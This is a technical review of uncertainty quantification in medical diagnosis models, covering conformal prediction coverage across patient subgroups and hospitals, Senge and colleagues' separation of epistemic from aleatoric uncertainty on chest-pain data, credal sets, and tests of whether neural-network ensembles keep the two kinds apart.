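Their main claim is that conformal prediction finds hidden risk. Among 28 patients with a low predicted risk and mostly single-diagnosis sets, two had the disease. Among 12 whose predicted risk was also nominally low but whose sets often contained both diagnoses, seven did. However, the average predicted risk was 48% among these 12, compared with 13% among the 28, so the probabilities alone would have predicted about six cases. The prediction sets mostly picked out patients near even odds, whom a doctor could have found by reading the probability.

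### Skin lesions, subgroups and new hospitals

Skin images are a natural test of coverage in subgroups because the public collections come mostly from light-skinned patients. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) combined Google's Derm Foundation model with a small neural network and tested it on a collection of mostly Caucasian patients and a Korean hospital's collection of Asian patients. Overall coverage matched the 80% target on both. Across subgroups by age, sex and type of lesion in the mostly Caucasian collection, the true diagnosis was among the two most probable ones in the set for 80% to 100% of cases. The Asian collection doesn't record age or sex, but across types of lesion the range was about 70% to 90%.

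They read this as evidence of fairness, but they measured top-two accuracy, so coverage could still differ between the groups. An average can conceal cases like one in the paper, in which a patient with a dermatofibroma (a benign growth that is rare in this collection) received a set with three other diagnoses, two of them cancers.

*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares coverage and set size across subgroups of skin-lesion patients. Both varied more by lesion type and body part than by age or sex, so checking only age and sex could miss the groups with the lowest coverage. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), standard conformal prediction reached its overall coverage target on MIMIC-IV, a large American database of hospital records, but coverage was lower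 in several clinically important groups.

Methods that correct this often enlarge the sets, which makes the sets less useful. Some newer methods try to improve coverage without knowing which group a patient belongs to. For example, the method based on trust scores improved coverage across skin types on a collection of clinical photographs without using skin-type labels. Such methods do not need a separate calibration set for every group, but an improvement in measured coverage is weaker than the guarantee that separate calibration gives.

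All these guarantees fail under distribution shift, because patients from a new hospital are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue images from three clinics, and coverage fell below the target on images from two others. Coverage also fell short when they kept the images from the original clinics but changed the proportion that showed tumours, so a hospital with the same scanners but sicker patients can lose the guarantee too. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, four conformal methods with a 95% coverage target reached between 78% and 85% on patients from another source. One of the four included an explicit correction for the difference between the patient groups, but it did no better than the same method without the correction. Mehrtens and colleagues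 did restore coverage at the new clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 local images, but each new hospital needs its own labelled images.

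## How Senge et al. separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty

Conformal prediction can give the same confidence and credibility values for the man with two hundred comparable patients and the woman with two. In 2014, Senge, Bösner and colleagues proposed a method in *Reliable Classification* that distinguishes between these cases. For each patient, it returns four numbers that add up to 1: the degrees of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and a degree of preference for each of two diagnoses. They tried it on people who had seen their family doctor about chest pain.

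### Why averaging hides ignorance

Many different models could have produced the same training data. Bayesian statistics handles this by averaging over them. Each model M gets a weight P(M | D), its probability given the data D, and the predicted probability of disease for a patient with features x is the weighted average

P(disease | x) = ∫ M(x) dP(M | D),

where M(x) is the probability of disease according to model M.

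Senge and colleagues use a coin to show that the average hides how much is known. One person is certain that the coin is fair, so all the weight is on a single model and the average is 1/2. Another knows nothing about the coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally probable. The average is again 1/2, although only the second person has anything left to learn about the coin. The same problem arises with the man and the woman with chest pain. If all models start with equal weight, the average is 50% whether one of two patients had the disease or 100 of 200 did.

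A Bayesian could reply that the weights are much more spread out in the woman's case, and that nobody has to discard this information. Many methods for neural networks do use the spread, usually by measuring it with entropy. But Senge and colleagues also object that probabilities must add up to 1. Raising the probability of disease lowers the probability of no disease by the same amount, so a probability cannot express that both are entirely possible. They therefore use possibility theory, where each diagnosis has a plausibility between 0 and 1 and the two plausibilities need not add up to 1, so someone who knows nothing can give both a plausibility of 1.

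### From plausible models to plausible diagnoses

The method first rates every model by its relative likelihood,

π(M) = L(M) / L(M*),

where L(M) is the probability of the training data according to M, and M* is the model for which that probability is highest. The best model has a relative likelihood of 1.

Suppose each model is a number θ, the probability of disease among patients like the woman. One of the two patients comparable to her was ill, so the relative likelihood of θ is 4θ(1 − θ). At θ = 0.7 this is 0.84, which makes 0.7 nearly as plausible as 0.5. Of the 200 patients comparable to the man, 100 were ill, so the relative likelihood is [4θ(1 − θ)]¹⁰⁰, which is less than one ten-millionth at θ = 0.7.

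Next, the method measures how strongly each model supports each diagnosis. Support for disease is max(2M(x) − 1, 0). It is 0 for any probability up to 50%, 0.5 at 75% and 1 at 100%. Disease is then plausible to the extent that there is a model which is plausible itself and also supports disease:

π(disease) = sup over M of min[ L(M)/L(M*), max(2M(x) − 1, 0) ]

π(no disease) = sup over M of min[ L(M)/L(M*), max(1 − 2M(x), 0) ]

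The minimum stands for "and", because a model counts only as much as the lower of its two scores. The supremum, the highest value any model reaches, stands for "there is". One model with two high scores is enough to make the supremum high, so ignorance is not averaged away across models.

The table shows the calculation of π(disease) for a few models.

| θ | Support for disease | Relative likelihood, woman | Smaller of the two | Relative likelihood, man | Smaller of the two |
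|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | **0.14** |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.62** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As θ rises above 0.5, support grows and relative likelihood falls, so the best compromise is where they are equal. For the woman, solving 4θ(1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 gives θ ≈ 0.81 and a plausibility of 0.62. For the man, they are equal at θ ≈ 0.57, with a plausibility of 0.14. Half the patients in each group were ill, so "no disease" has the same plausibility as "disease".

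### The two degrees of uncertainty

The final step is short:

epistemic uncertainty = min[ π(disease), π(no disease) ]

aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − max[ π(disease), π(no disease) ]

Epistemic uncertainty is the degree to which both diagnoses are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is the degree to which neither is. These two degrees and the degree of preference for the more plausible diagnosis sum to 1. Senge and colleagues took this scheme from the theory of preferences, where a person may fail to choose between two options because they are equally good (indifference) or because they cannot yet be compared (incomparability).

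Applying the formulas to groups of different sizes gives the following results.

| Ill patients in the group | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patients at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 (the woman) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 100 of 200 (the man) | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 for disease |
| 0 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 for no disease |

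The method's results for the man and the woman differ in the right direction. It also gives sensible results at the extremes. With no data, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. If the probability of disease, α, is known exactly, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is the smaller of 2α and 2(1 − α).

The aleatoric figure rises from 0.38 to 0.93 as evenly divided groups get larger. If aleatoric uncertainty is what remains however many patients the model learns from, it should not depend on how many there have been so far. The figure is better understood as the amount of aleatoric uncertainty that the data have established to date. It can also be too high. If the true risk among patients like the woman were 1%, unlimited data would bring her aleatoric uncertainty down to 0.02, but it is currently 0.38 because one of the two patients so far happened to be ill. *Robustness quantification*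 (2025), a paper on judging individual predictions, raises the general objection that nobody can reliably quantify aleatoric uncertainty without also quantifying epistemic uncertainty, which is itself very hard.

### Why five healthy patients look like enough

The last row of the table is more worrying for medicine, because five comparable patients, all healthy, leave an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.03. Yet if the true risk were 45%, all five would still be healthy about one time in twenty. With the losses used earlier for chest pain, a doctor should rule out heart disease only when its probability is below 2.5%, and five patients are far too few to establish that.

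The epistemic uncertainty is so low because support for a diagnosis begins at a probability of 50%. The method measures doubt about which diagnosis is more probable, so it treats models that put the risk at 1%, 10% and 45% as agreeing. This is the right measure when a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful. When they are not, a patient can have low epistemic uncertainty and still need a doctor to decide whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Support could presumably start at the treatment threshold instead, but the formulas would then need a new definition of full support on each side of the threshold.

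### The chest-pain study

The data came from 74 German general practitioners, who recruited patients aged 35 or over with chest pain. The researchers contacted patients and doctors again after six weeks and six months. A panel of a cardiologist, a general practitioner and a research staff member then reviewed each case and decided whether coronary heart disease had caused the pain. The panel attributed the pain to coronary heart disease in 135 of the 1,199 patients.

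Senge and colleagues used five yes-or-no features: whether the patient thought the pain came from the heart, whether pressing on the chest reproduced it, whether the patient had known vascular disease, whether the pain depended on exercise, and a criterion that combined age and sex. The doctors had also recorded their own estimates of the probability of coronary disease. Such estimates are rare in data of this kind and allow a comparison with human uncertainty.

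Five such features allow only 32 kinds of patient. The first classifier, which the paper calls a table classifier, counts how many patients of each kind had the disease. The second, logistic regression, assumes that each feature changes the odds of disease by the same factor whatever the values of the other features, so it learns about each kind of patient from all the others.

In ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.921 and the table classifier 0.916. Basing the answer on the degrees of preference instead of the usual probabilities gave 0.921 and 0.915, so the extra information about uncertainty came with almost no loss of accuracy.

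The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because answering "no disease" for all 1,199 patients would score 0.887. The paper's breakdown by kind of patient adds up to only 767 people, about 60 of them ill, and on those the same answer would score 0.922. In this breakdown, logistic regression diagnosed the disease almost exclusively in two small groups, and its error rates imply that it missed about three quarters of the ill patients. The doctors made more errors overall, but many of theirs were false alarms. For example, among 82 patients who suspected a heart problem but had none of the other four features marked, nobody was ill, and the doctors diagnosed the disease in about 12. A doctor may reasonably accept more false alarms, and therefore lower accuracy, to avoid missing sick patients.

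Senge and colleagues then trained both classifiers on samples of increasing size, up to somewhat more than 200 patients. As the samples grew, average epistemic uncertainty fell, while average aleatoric uncertainty rose slightly at first and then stayed at about 0.1. Epistemic uncertainty was much higher for the table classifier than for logistic regression, as one would expect from a classifier that has to learn about 32 kinds of patient separately.

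Senge et al. also compared the methods' uncertainty with the doctors'. They scored a doctor's uncertainty as 1 for an estimate of 50%, falling to 0 for an estimate of 0% or 100%. The rank correlation between this score and the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty was just above 0.5 for logistic regression and 0.43 for the table classifier. This suggests that doctors and classifiers found some of the same patients difficult, even though the doctors had more information than the five features the classifiers used. The correlation is not evidence that the methods separate the two types of uncertainty correctly, because a doctor's estimate of 50% does not show whether the uncertainty was epistemic or aleatoric.

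The correlation between epistemic uncertainty and the size of the patient's group was −0.91 for the table classifier and −0.15 for logistic regression. The table classifier computes epistemic uncertainty only from the numbers of ill and healthy patients in a group, so small groups were almost bound to have high epistemic uncertainty. The strong correlation is useful confirmation that the calculation does what its designers intended, but it would be just as strong if epistemic uncertainty had nothing to do with wrong diagnoses.

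### What the rejection test measured

The most direct test was an accuracy-rejection curve, which rose for both classifiers. It also rose when Senge and colleagues ranked patients by the doctors' uncertainty, and when they repeated the test with logistic regression on eight standard data sets.

But Senge et al. ranked patients by the sum of the two uncertainties, so the test could not show whether separating them helps. For any group in which half the patients are ill, the sum is exactly 1. The system would therefore abstain on the man and the woman first, and at the same time, as it would under Chow's rule.

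For logistic regression, average epistemic uncertainty was 0.000 in all but two groups, which together contained 19 of the 767 patients. The sum of the two uncertainties was therefore almost entirely aleatoric, and aleatoric uncertainty closely follows the distance of the predicted probability from 50%. A rejection curve based on the ordinary probabilities would probably have looked much the same, but the paper does not include one.

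Arguing for deferral when epistemic uncertainty is high requires comparing the doctors' errors with the classifiers' on those patients, and the published figures allow a rough comparison. The table classifier's average epistemic uncertainty was above 0.3 in eight groups, which had 22 patients in total. The doctors made 9 errors on these patients, the table classifier roughly 8 and logistic regression roughly 5. Across all 767 patients, the doctors were wrong in only 11% of cases. Patients who were rare in the data were thus hard for the doctors too, and handing them over would not have reduced the number of errors. However, 22 patients are far too few to settle the matter, and this comparison again counts missed cases and false alarms equally.

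In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) rejected cases by each kind of uncertainty separately, a test that was missing in 2014. Eyke Hüllermeier, a computer scientist, was the senior author of the chest-pain study and has worked on most of its successors. They used random forests of 50 decision trees. Each tree divides the patients into groups, so the formulas for a single group apply directly, and the forest's uncertainty is the average over its trees. They show results for two standard data sets, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test cases.

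Accuracy rose whether the forest rejected cases by aleatoric or by epistemic uncertainty, and computing the two from relative likelihood rather than entropy made no systematic difference. Shaker and Hüllermeier find this plausible, since both kinds of uncertainty are good reasons to abstain. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to defer only when epistemic uncertainty is high, because such a system would keep answering aleatorically uncertain cases, which it often gets wrong. A rejection curve also can't show what happens to a case after the system rejects it. As Shaker and Hüllermeier point out, data sets record diagnoses but not the true amount of uncertainty, so researchers have to judge these measures by their usefulness for some decision.

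The distinction should matter, for example, when a hospital chooses which cases to label. It may have thousands of records without a confirmed diagnosis but only enough money for experts to review a few hundred. The usual strategy is to pick the cases the classifier is least certain about, but this wastes effort on patients like the man, whose 50% would not change. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) instead select the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, using the measure of Senge and colleagues. In their version based on neighbouring cases, a case with no labelled neighbours has an epistemic uncertainty of 1 by definition. They call the method's performance promising.

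### When the model is wrong

Senge and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the model assumptions as correct. The supremum runs over the models in a chosen class, so a model outside that class adds nothing to epistemic uncertainty, however reasonable it is.

They illustrate this with a new case some distance from the training examples. Every straight line that separates the two classes puts the case on the negative side, so someone who assumes a straight boundary has no doubt about the answer. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some fit the data equally well but put the case on the positive side. Epistemic uncertainty therefore rises from none to a good deal, even though the data are the same.

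In the chest-pain data, one combination of features occurred in only one patient. When that patient was held out for testing, the table classifier had no comparable patients in its training data, and its epistemic uncertainty was 0.999. For the same patient, logistic regression had an epistemic uncertainty of 0.000 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.465. Its low epistemic uncertainty was justified if the features act independently, because other patients had supplied enough information about each feature. But if vascular disease and pain on exertion mean more together than separately, it was unjustified, and a doctor could not tell this from the model's output.

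Epistemic uncertainty can be computed only after someone chooses between these classifiers, and the choice moved this patient's value from one end of the scale to the other. The ovarian cancer models of Barreñada and colleagues showed the same dependence on modelling choices. From a restrictive model's low epistemic uncertainty, a doctor can therefore conclude only that the model's assumptions and the data together leave little room for doubt.

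### Two senses of "reducible"

Papers on this subject usually define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. But a doctor can reduce uncertainty in two different ways, by learning from more patients or by gathering more information about the patient being diagnosed.

The introduction to the chest-pain paper uses the second sense. A doctor who knows nothing relevant about a patient is completely ignorant of the diagnosis, and medical tests remove this ignorance step by step. Another example, of a doctor who consults the literature or a colleague about an unfamiliar disease, is closer to the first sense. The formulas capture only the first sense. They keep the features fixed, so only more evidence about patients with those features can lower epistemic uncertainty. Any uncertainty that a further test could remove counts as aleatoric. *On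 the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) explicitly lists a lack of informative features among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty.

The chest-pain data illustrate the effect of a doctor asking one more question. Of the 103 patients who suspected their heart was the cause, met the criterion for age and sex, and had neither of the next two features marked, 19 were ill. The fifth feature, pain that depends on exercise, divides the 103 patients into groups of 86 and 17. Applying the formulas for a single group to these counts gives the following values.

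| Group | Ill | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 103 | 19 (18%) | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Pain does not depend on exercise | 12 of 86 (14%) | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Pain depends on exercise | 7 of 17 (41%) | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Averaged over the 103 patients, what a doctor learned from the question lowered aleatoric ("irreducible") uncertainty from 0.31 to 0.28 and raised epistemic ("reducible") uncertainty from 0 to 0.04. For the 17 with pain on exertion, total uncertainty more than doubled, but the question was still worth asking because it showed that their risk was 41%, not 18%.

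A coronary scan could help either patient, while a larger registry would help only the woman. A doctor who read the labels literally could therefore make the wrong decision, taking the man's aleatoric uncertainty of 0.86 as a reason to stop investigating and the woman's epistemic uncertainty of 0.62 as a reason to order tests.

### More than two diagnoses

The 2014 method handles two diagnoses. *Reliable Multi-class Classification based on Pairwise Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Destercke and colleagues, 2018) extends it to any number by comparing them in pairs, so five diagnoses give ten pairs. For each pair, the extended method trains a classifier on only those patients who had one of the two diagnoses, then computes the four numbers for the new patient.

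The ten results may contradict one another. For example, the first diagnosis may beat the second, the second may beat the third, and the third may beat the first. To find a consistent ordering, Nguyen and colleagues treat the four numbers for each pair as the probabilities of four relations: the first diagnosis is preferable, the second is preferable, the two are equally good, or the two cannot be compared. They multiply the probabilities across all pairs, as if the pairs were independent, and search for the consistent ordering with the highest product. The final prediction set consists of every diagnosis that no other diagnosis beats.

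In their worked example with five classes, the comparison between classes 1 and 2 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.6, so the best ordering leaves them incomparable. Both rank above class 3, which ranks above classes 4 and 5. The aleatoric uncertainty between classes 4 and 5 is 0.5, and they are ranked as equals. The prediction set is {1, 2}. If these were diagnoses, a doctor would learn that two remain because there is too little data to compare them. A conformal prediction set does not give this reason. However, the method does not guarantee how often the set contains the true class.

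Nguyen and colleagues tested the new method on 15 standard data sets against a voting method that always gives one answer and another method that returns sets. The comparison with voting depended on how much credit a set of two answers received for including the correct one. When it received 0.80 of the credit for a correct single answer, the new method scored significantly higher than voting. At 0.65, the difference was no longer significant. On the one data set about skin disease, the scores at 0.65 were 96.46 for the new method and 96.43 for voting. The experiments used only the final sets, so they did not test whether it helps anyone to know that two diagnoses are incomparable rather than equally good.

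### From two numbers to sets of probabilities

Hüllermeier's group has since kept the relative likelihood but largely dropped the plausibilities built on it. In *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) compare ordinary Bayesian averaging with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that are all considered reasonable. With a credal set, the prediction for a patient is a range of probabilities, and the width of the range reflects ignorance.

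In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) build such sets by keeping every model whose relative likelihood is at least α. In large samples, α = 0.15 corresponds roughly to a 95% confidence interval for a single probability. With this α, the woman's risk lies between 4% and 96%, the man's between 43% and 57%, and that of the group of five healthy patients between 0% and 32%.

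These ranges avoid the problem with the 50% boundary. In one of the measures that Shaker and Hüllermeier discuss, total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Entropy here runs from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 when the odds are even. The table compares this measure, calculated for α = 0.15, with the original one.

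| Ill patients in the group | Range of risk | Epistemic, original | Epistemic, from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 4% to 96% | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 100 of 200 | 43% to 57% | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 32% | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The two measures agree about the man and the woman but disagree completely about the five healthy patients. The newer one accounts for the large difference between a risk of nearly zero and a risk of almost a third when it is unclear which is right. It is clearly the better measure for a disease that doctors must rule out at low probabilities, though the range of possible risks may be more useful to a doctor than either number.

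The method depends on an arbitrary threshold, α. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, a fair coin lands heads six times in ten flips. The true probability of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so the set for α = 0.9 excludes it. A lower α makes the set include the true probability more often but gives wider ranges, and the theory provides no rule for choosing α.

Nobody can search through all the neural networks that fit the data reasonably well. Even with five features, Senge and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds of optimisation for each prediction. Löhr and colleagues train one network as well as they can, then train several others and stop each one early, when its relative likelihood reaches a chosen value between α and 1. Each of these starts with a very strong bias towards a different class, so the set of predictions covers every possible answer at first and shrinks during training.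 Without these different starting biases, separately trained networks tend to make similar predictions, and their agreement makes the ensemble understate the epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) derives a plausible interval for the probability of each class without retraining an ensemble, which would take too much computation for the largest models.

All of these methods still take the class of models as given, and researchers evaluate them mainly on general benchmarks. For instance, *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) proposes new measures for the sets of Löhr and colleagues and tests them on image classifiers that may abstain. The score in these tests depends on the cases the classifier keeps, and no clinician diagnoses the rest.

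## Whether neural networks can keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart

A neural network that reads scans has millions of adjustable weights, and many settings of those weights would fit its training images about equally well. An ordinary network uses one setting and returns one list of probabilities for each image. That list does not show which kind of uncertainty led to a probability of 50%, so researchers compare the predictions from several settings that all fit the data. Where the predictions differ, the training data are not enough to determine which is right, so researchers use the disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

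### Ensembles, dropout and evidential networks

To build an ensemble, developers train the same network several times, starting from different random weights each time. Every new image goes through all the networks. The average of their answers is the prediction, and the spread shows how much they disagree. Training takes more computation with each added network, so most ensembles have only five to ten.

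Dropout at prediction time needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer for the same image on each pass, and 30 to 50 passes can stand in for an ensemble. The Bayesian neural networks discussed below learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and draw new weights from those distributions on each pass.

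Dropout was an early and popular way to estimate uncertainty in medical imaging. In 2017, Leibig, Allken and colleagues used it to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and found that referring the most uncertain cases improved performance on the rest. Ensembles have since become the usual standard of comparison. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) cites earlier findings that dropout understates uncertainty and can leave a network confident about inputs far from its training data.

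An evidential network needs only one pass. It returns a positive number for each diagnosis, α₁ to α_K, instead of a probability. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities, and behave like counts of earlier patients. If they add up to α₀, the predicted probability of diagnosis k is μ_k = α_k/α₀. The variance of that probability, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is μ_k(1 − μ_k)/(α₀ + 1). Outputs of 2 and 2 give a probability of 50% with a variance of 0.05, while outputs of 101 and 101 give 50% with a variance of 0.001. These would be reasonable figures for the woman with two comparable patients and the man with two hundred.

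But an evidential network learns α₀ from images labelled with a diagnosis, not by counting patients, and the labels do not record how much evidence there was for each kind of image. How far α₀ falls for an unfamiliar image therefore depends heavily on the training formula, and a low value does not necessarily mean that there were few comparable patients. Toure and Stephens add that the mean and α₀ determine all the variances and correlations. Two images with the same mean and α₀ therefore get the same epistemic uncertainty, even if the members of an ensemble would disagree about them in quite different ways.

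*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The two evidential methods were the best at giving wrong answers a higher uncertainty than right ones. However, they were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy from every method.

### Splitting the entropy

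For ensembles and repeated passes, the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to split the entropy of the average prediction. The entropy of a list of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. With two diagnoses it again runs from 0 to 1, measured in bits. If p̄ is the average of the predictions p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ of M members, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, which counts as aleatoric because each member's weights are fixed, so its entropy doesn't include uncertainty about them. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the diagnosis and the choice of member. It measures how much the members' predictions differ and counts as epistemic.

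Suppose one member of an ensemble gives a 90% probability of disease and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, so the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between the members and are the epistemic part. If both members give 50%, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

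The formula also works for a continuous range of models. The table applies it to the patients with chest pain, assuming that every risk from 0 to 100% was equally likely before any data came in. The last row is the earlier example in which a registry would show the woman's true risk to be either 1% or 99%.

| What the model has to go on | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
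| Two members, both 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 of 200 patients ill (the man) | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 1 of 2 patients ill (the woman) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| No comparable patients | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Risk is either 1% or 99% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The split puts the woman's epistemic uncertainty at about 40 times the man's, but it also attributes most of her uncertainty to aleatoric uncertainty based on only two patients.

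*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a good measure should have and shows that the entropy split lacks several. A model with no data should have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, but its score is only 0.28. The maximum of 1 occurs when the risk is certain to be either 0 or 100%, although anyone who knows that much already knows that the recorded features settle the diagnosis. The score also depends on where the plausible risks lie. If every risk between 30% and 70% is equally probable, the epistemic part is 0.04, but it doubles to 0.08 if the range is 45% to 85%. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than it measures ignorance.

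They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. With no data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale and the parts must add up, aleatoric uncertainty has to be zero, however random the disease is. The entropy split avoids this only by giving ignorance a low epistemic score. Its aleatoric figure is an average over all the risks that the data have not yet ruled out, so it can be too high when data are few, as can the figure of Senge and colleagues. For the woman it is 0.84 bits, but the correct value is 0.08 if her true risk is 1%.

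Mutual information can be defended as a measure of something definite, namely how many bits the uncertainty about the diagnosis would fall by, on average, if the patient's true risk were known. In the last row of the table, knowing the risk would nearly settle the diagnosis. With no comparable patients, however, the true risk might well turn out to be 40% or 60%, so knowing it would often leave the doctor almost as unsure as before. A hospital deciding whether to search a registry would want a number of this kind, although it measures bits and not harm to patients. It is less suitable for flagging unfamiliar patients, because complete ignorance can score lower than a disagreement between two well-defined possibilities.

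### Ranges instead of averages

Another response is to keep the whole set of the members' predictions instead of averaging them, as in the credal sets described earlier. Shaker and Hüllermeier discuss the generalised Hartley measure of epistemic uncertainty for such sets. With two diagnoses, it reduces to the width of the range, which is the highest probability of disease minus the lowest. Members that predict 90% and 10% score 0.8, and members that both predict 50% score 0. Of the ranges calculated earlier, the woman's (4% to 96%) scores 0.92 and the man's (43% to 57%) scores 0.14. A model with no data cannot rule out any probability of disease, so it scores 1. Moving a range up or down does not change its width.

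This meets two of the objections to mutual information. However, the width depends only on the two most extreme members, so one badly trained network can widen the range, and adding members can never narrow it. Wimmer and colleagues suggest looking beyond ordinary probability, but they warn that doing so may not make the two kinds of uncertainty easier to separate.

### Do the estimates respond to the right cause?

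Besides these objections to the formulas, Mucsányi and colleagues examined the estimates the formulas produce in practice. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods to which they could apply the entropy split. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images in ten classes, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Images that scored high on one measure almost always scored high on the other, so the second score added little information.

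Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attribute the rest to the formulas.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation is the wrong test. If the patients with unusual diseases also tend to have blurred scans, two perfectly accurate estimates will be correlated. What matters is whether each estimate stays put when only the other kind of uncertainty changes. They test this with two experiments:

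1. They train the network on between 1% and 100% of the data. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the data grow, and aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same.
2. They replace between 0% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise, and epistemic uncertainty should stay roughly the same.

With the entropy split, each estimate generally changed with the kind of uncertainty it was meant to measure, but also with the other kind. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, although more data cannot change aleatoric uncertainty itself. In a similar earlier experiment, Wimmer and colleagues found that the estimate fell in three of four cases. The difference may be due to training time, since de Jong and colleagues trained for longer on the smaller sets to avoid underfitting.

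An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave the most encouraging result. Its epistemic estimate followed the amount of training data and was almost unaffected by random labels, with a correlation of 0.015 between the estimate and the accuracy loss the labels caused. But its aleatoric estimate also followed the amount of training data closely, with a correlation of 0.947. A high epistemic score from this ensemble therefore mostly indicated too little training data, as it should, but a high aleatoric score could result from either too little data or random labels.

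Few medical networks are trained from scratch, because hospitals rarely have enough images. Developers often start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and adjust it. De Jong and colleagues combine their results into an error score that is 0 when the two kinds of uncertainty are perfectly separated. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch and 0.545 for one adjusted from a pretrained network.

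Toure and Stephens found the same pattern with random labels. They measured the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty, which should be zero. It was never above 0.05 for Bayesian networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but it was between 0.74 and 1.97 when they kept the layers of a pretrained network fixed and trained only a Bayesian final part. They suggest that pretraining explains much of what Mucsányi and colleagues found. That could be true of the ImageNet results, which came from pretrained networks. But according to de Jong and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network in that benchmark was trained from scratch, and its correlations were even higher.

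A doctor would have to use the split for individual patients, but all these experiments measure averages over a data set and do not show whether it is right for any one patient. De Jong and colleagues conclude that separated uncertainties "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" when the stakes are high.

### A boundary that moves

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviews 53 papers on signals such as heart and brain recordings. It considers a proposal from the field that hospitals respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. If a heart recording (ECG) has high epistemic uncertainty, a clinician would read it. If it has high aleatoric uncertainty, the hospital would make a new recording or order another test, because a second reader of the same recording could not do better. The review calls the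 proposal infeasible with current methods, because nobody can trust that an estimate of one kind of uncertainty actually measures that kind.

The proposal would be doubtful even with perfect estimates, because aleatoric uncertainty is relative to the features the model receives. A clinician often has more information, such as the patient's history or an earlier recording, and may therefore resolve a case that the model correctly labels aleatoric. Data preparation also affects which kind of uncertainty is present. Heavy filtering of a recording removes details that the network would have needed many patients to learn from, so some epistemic uncertainty becomes aleatoric.

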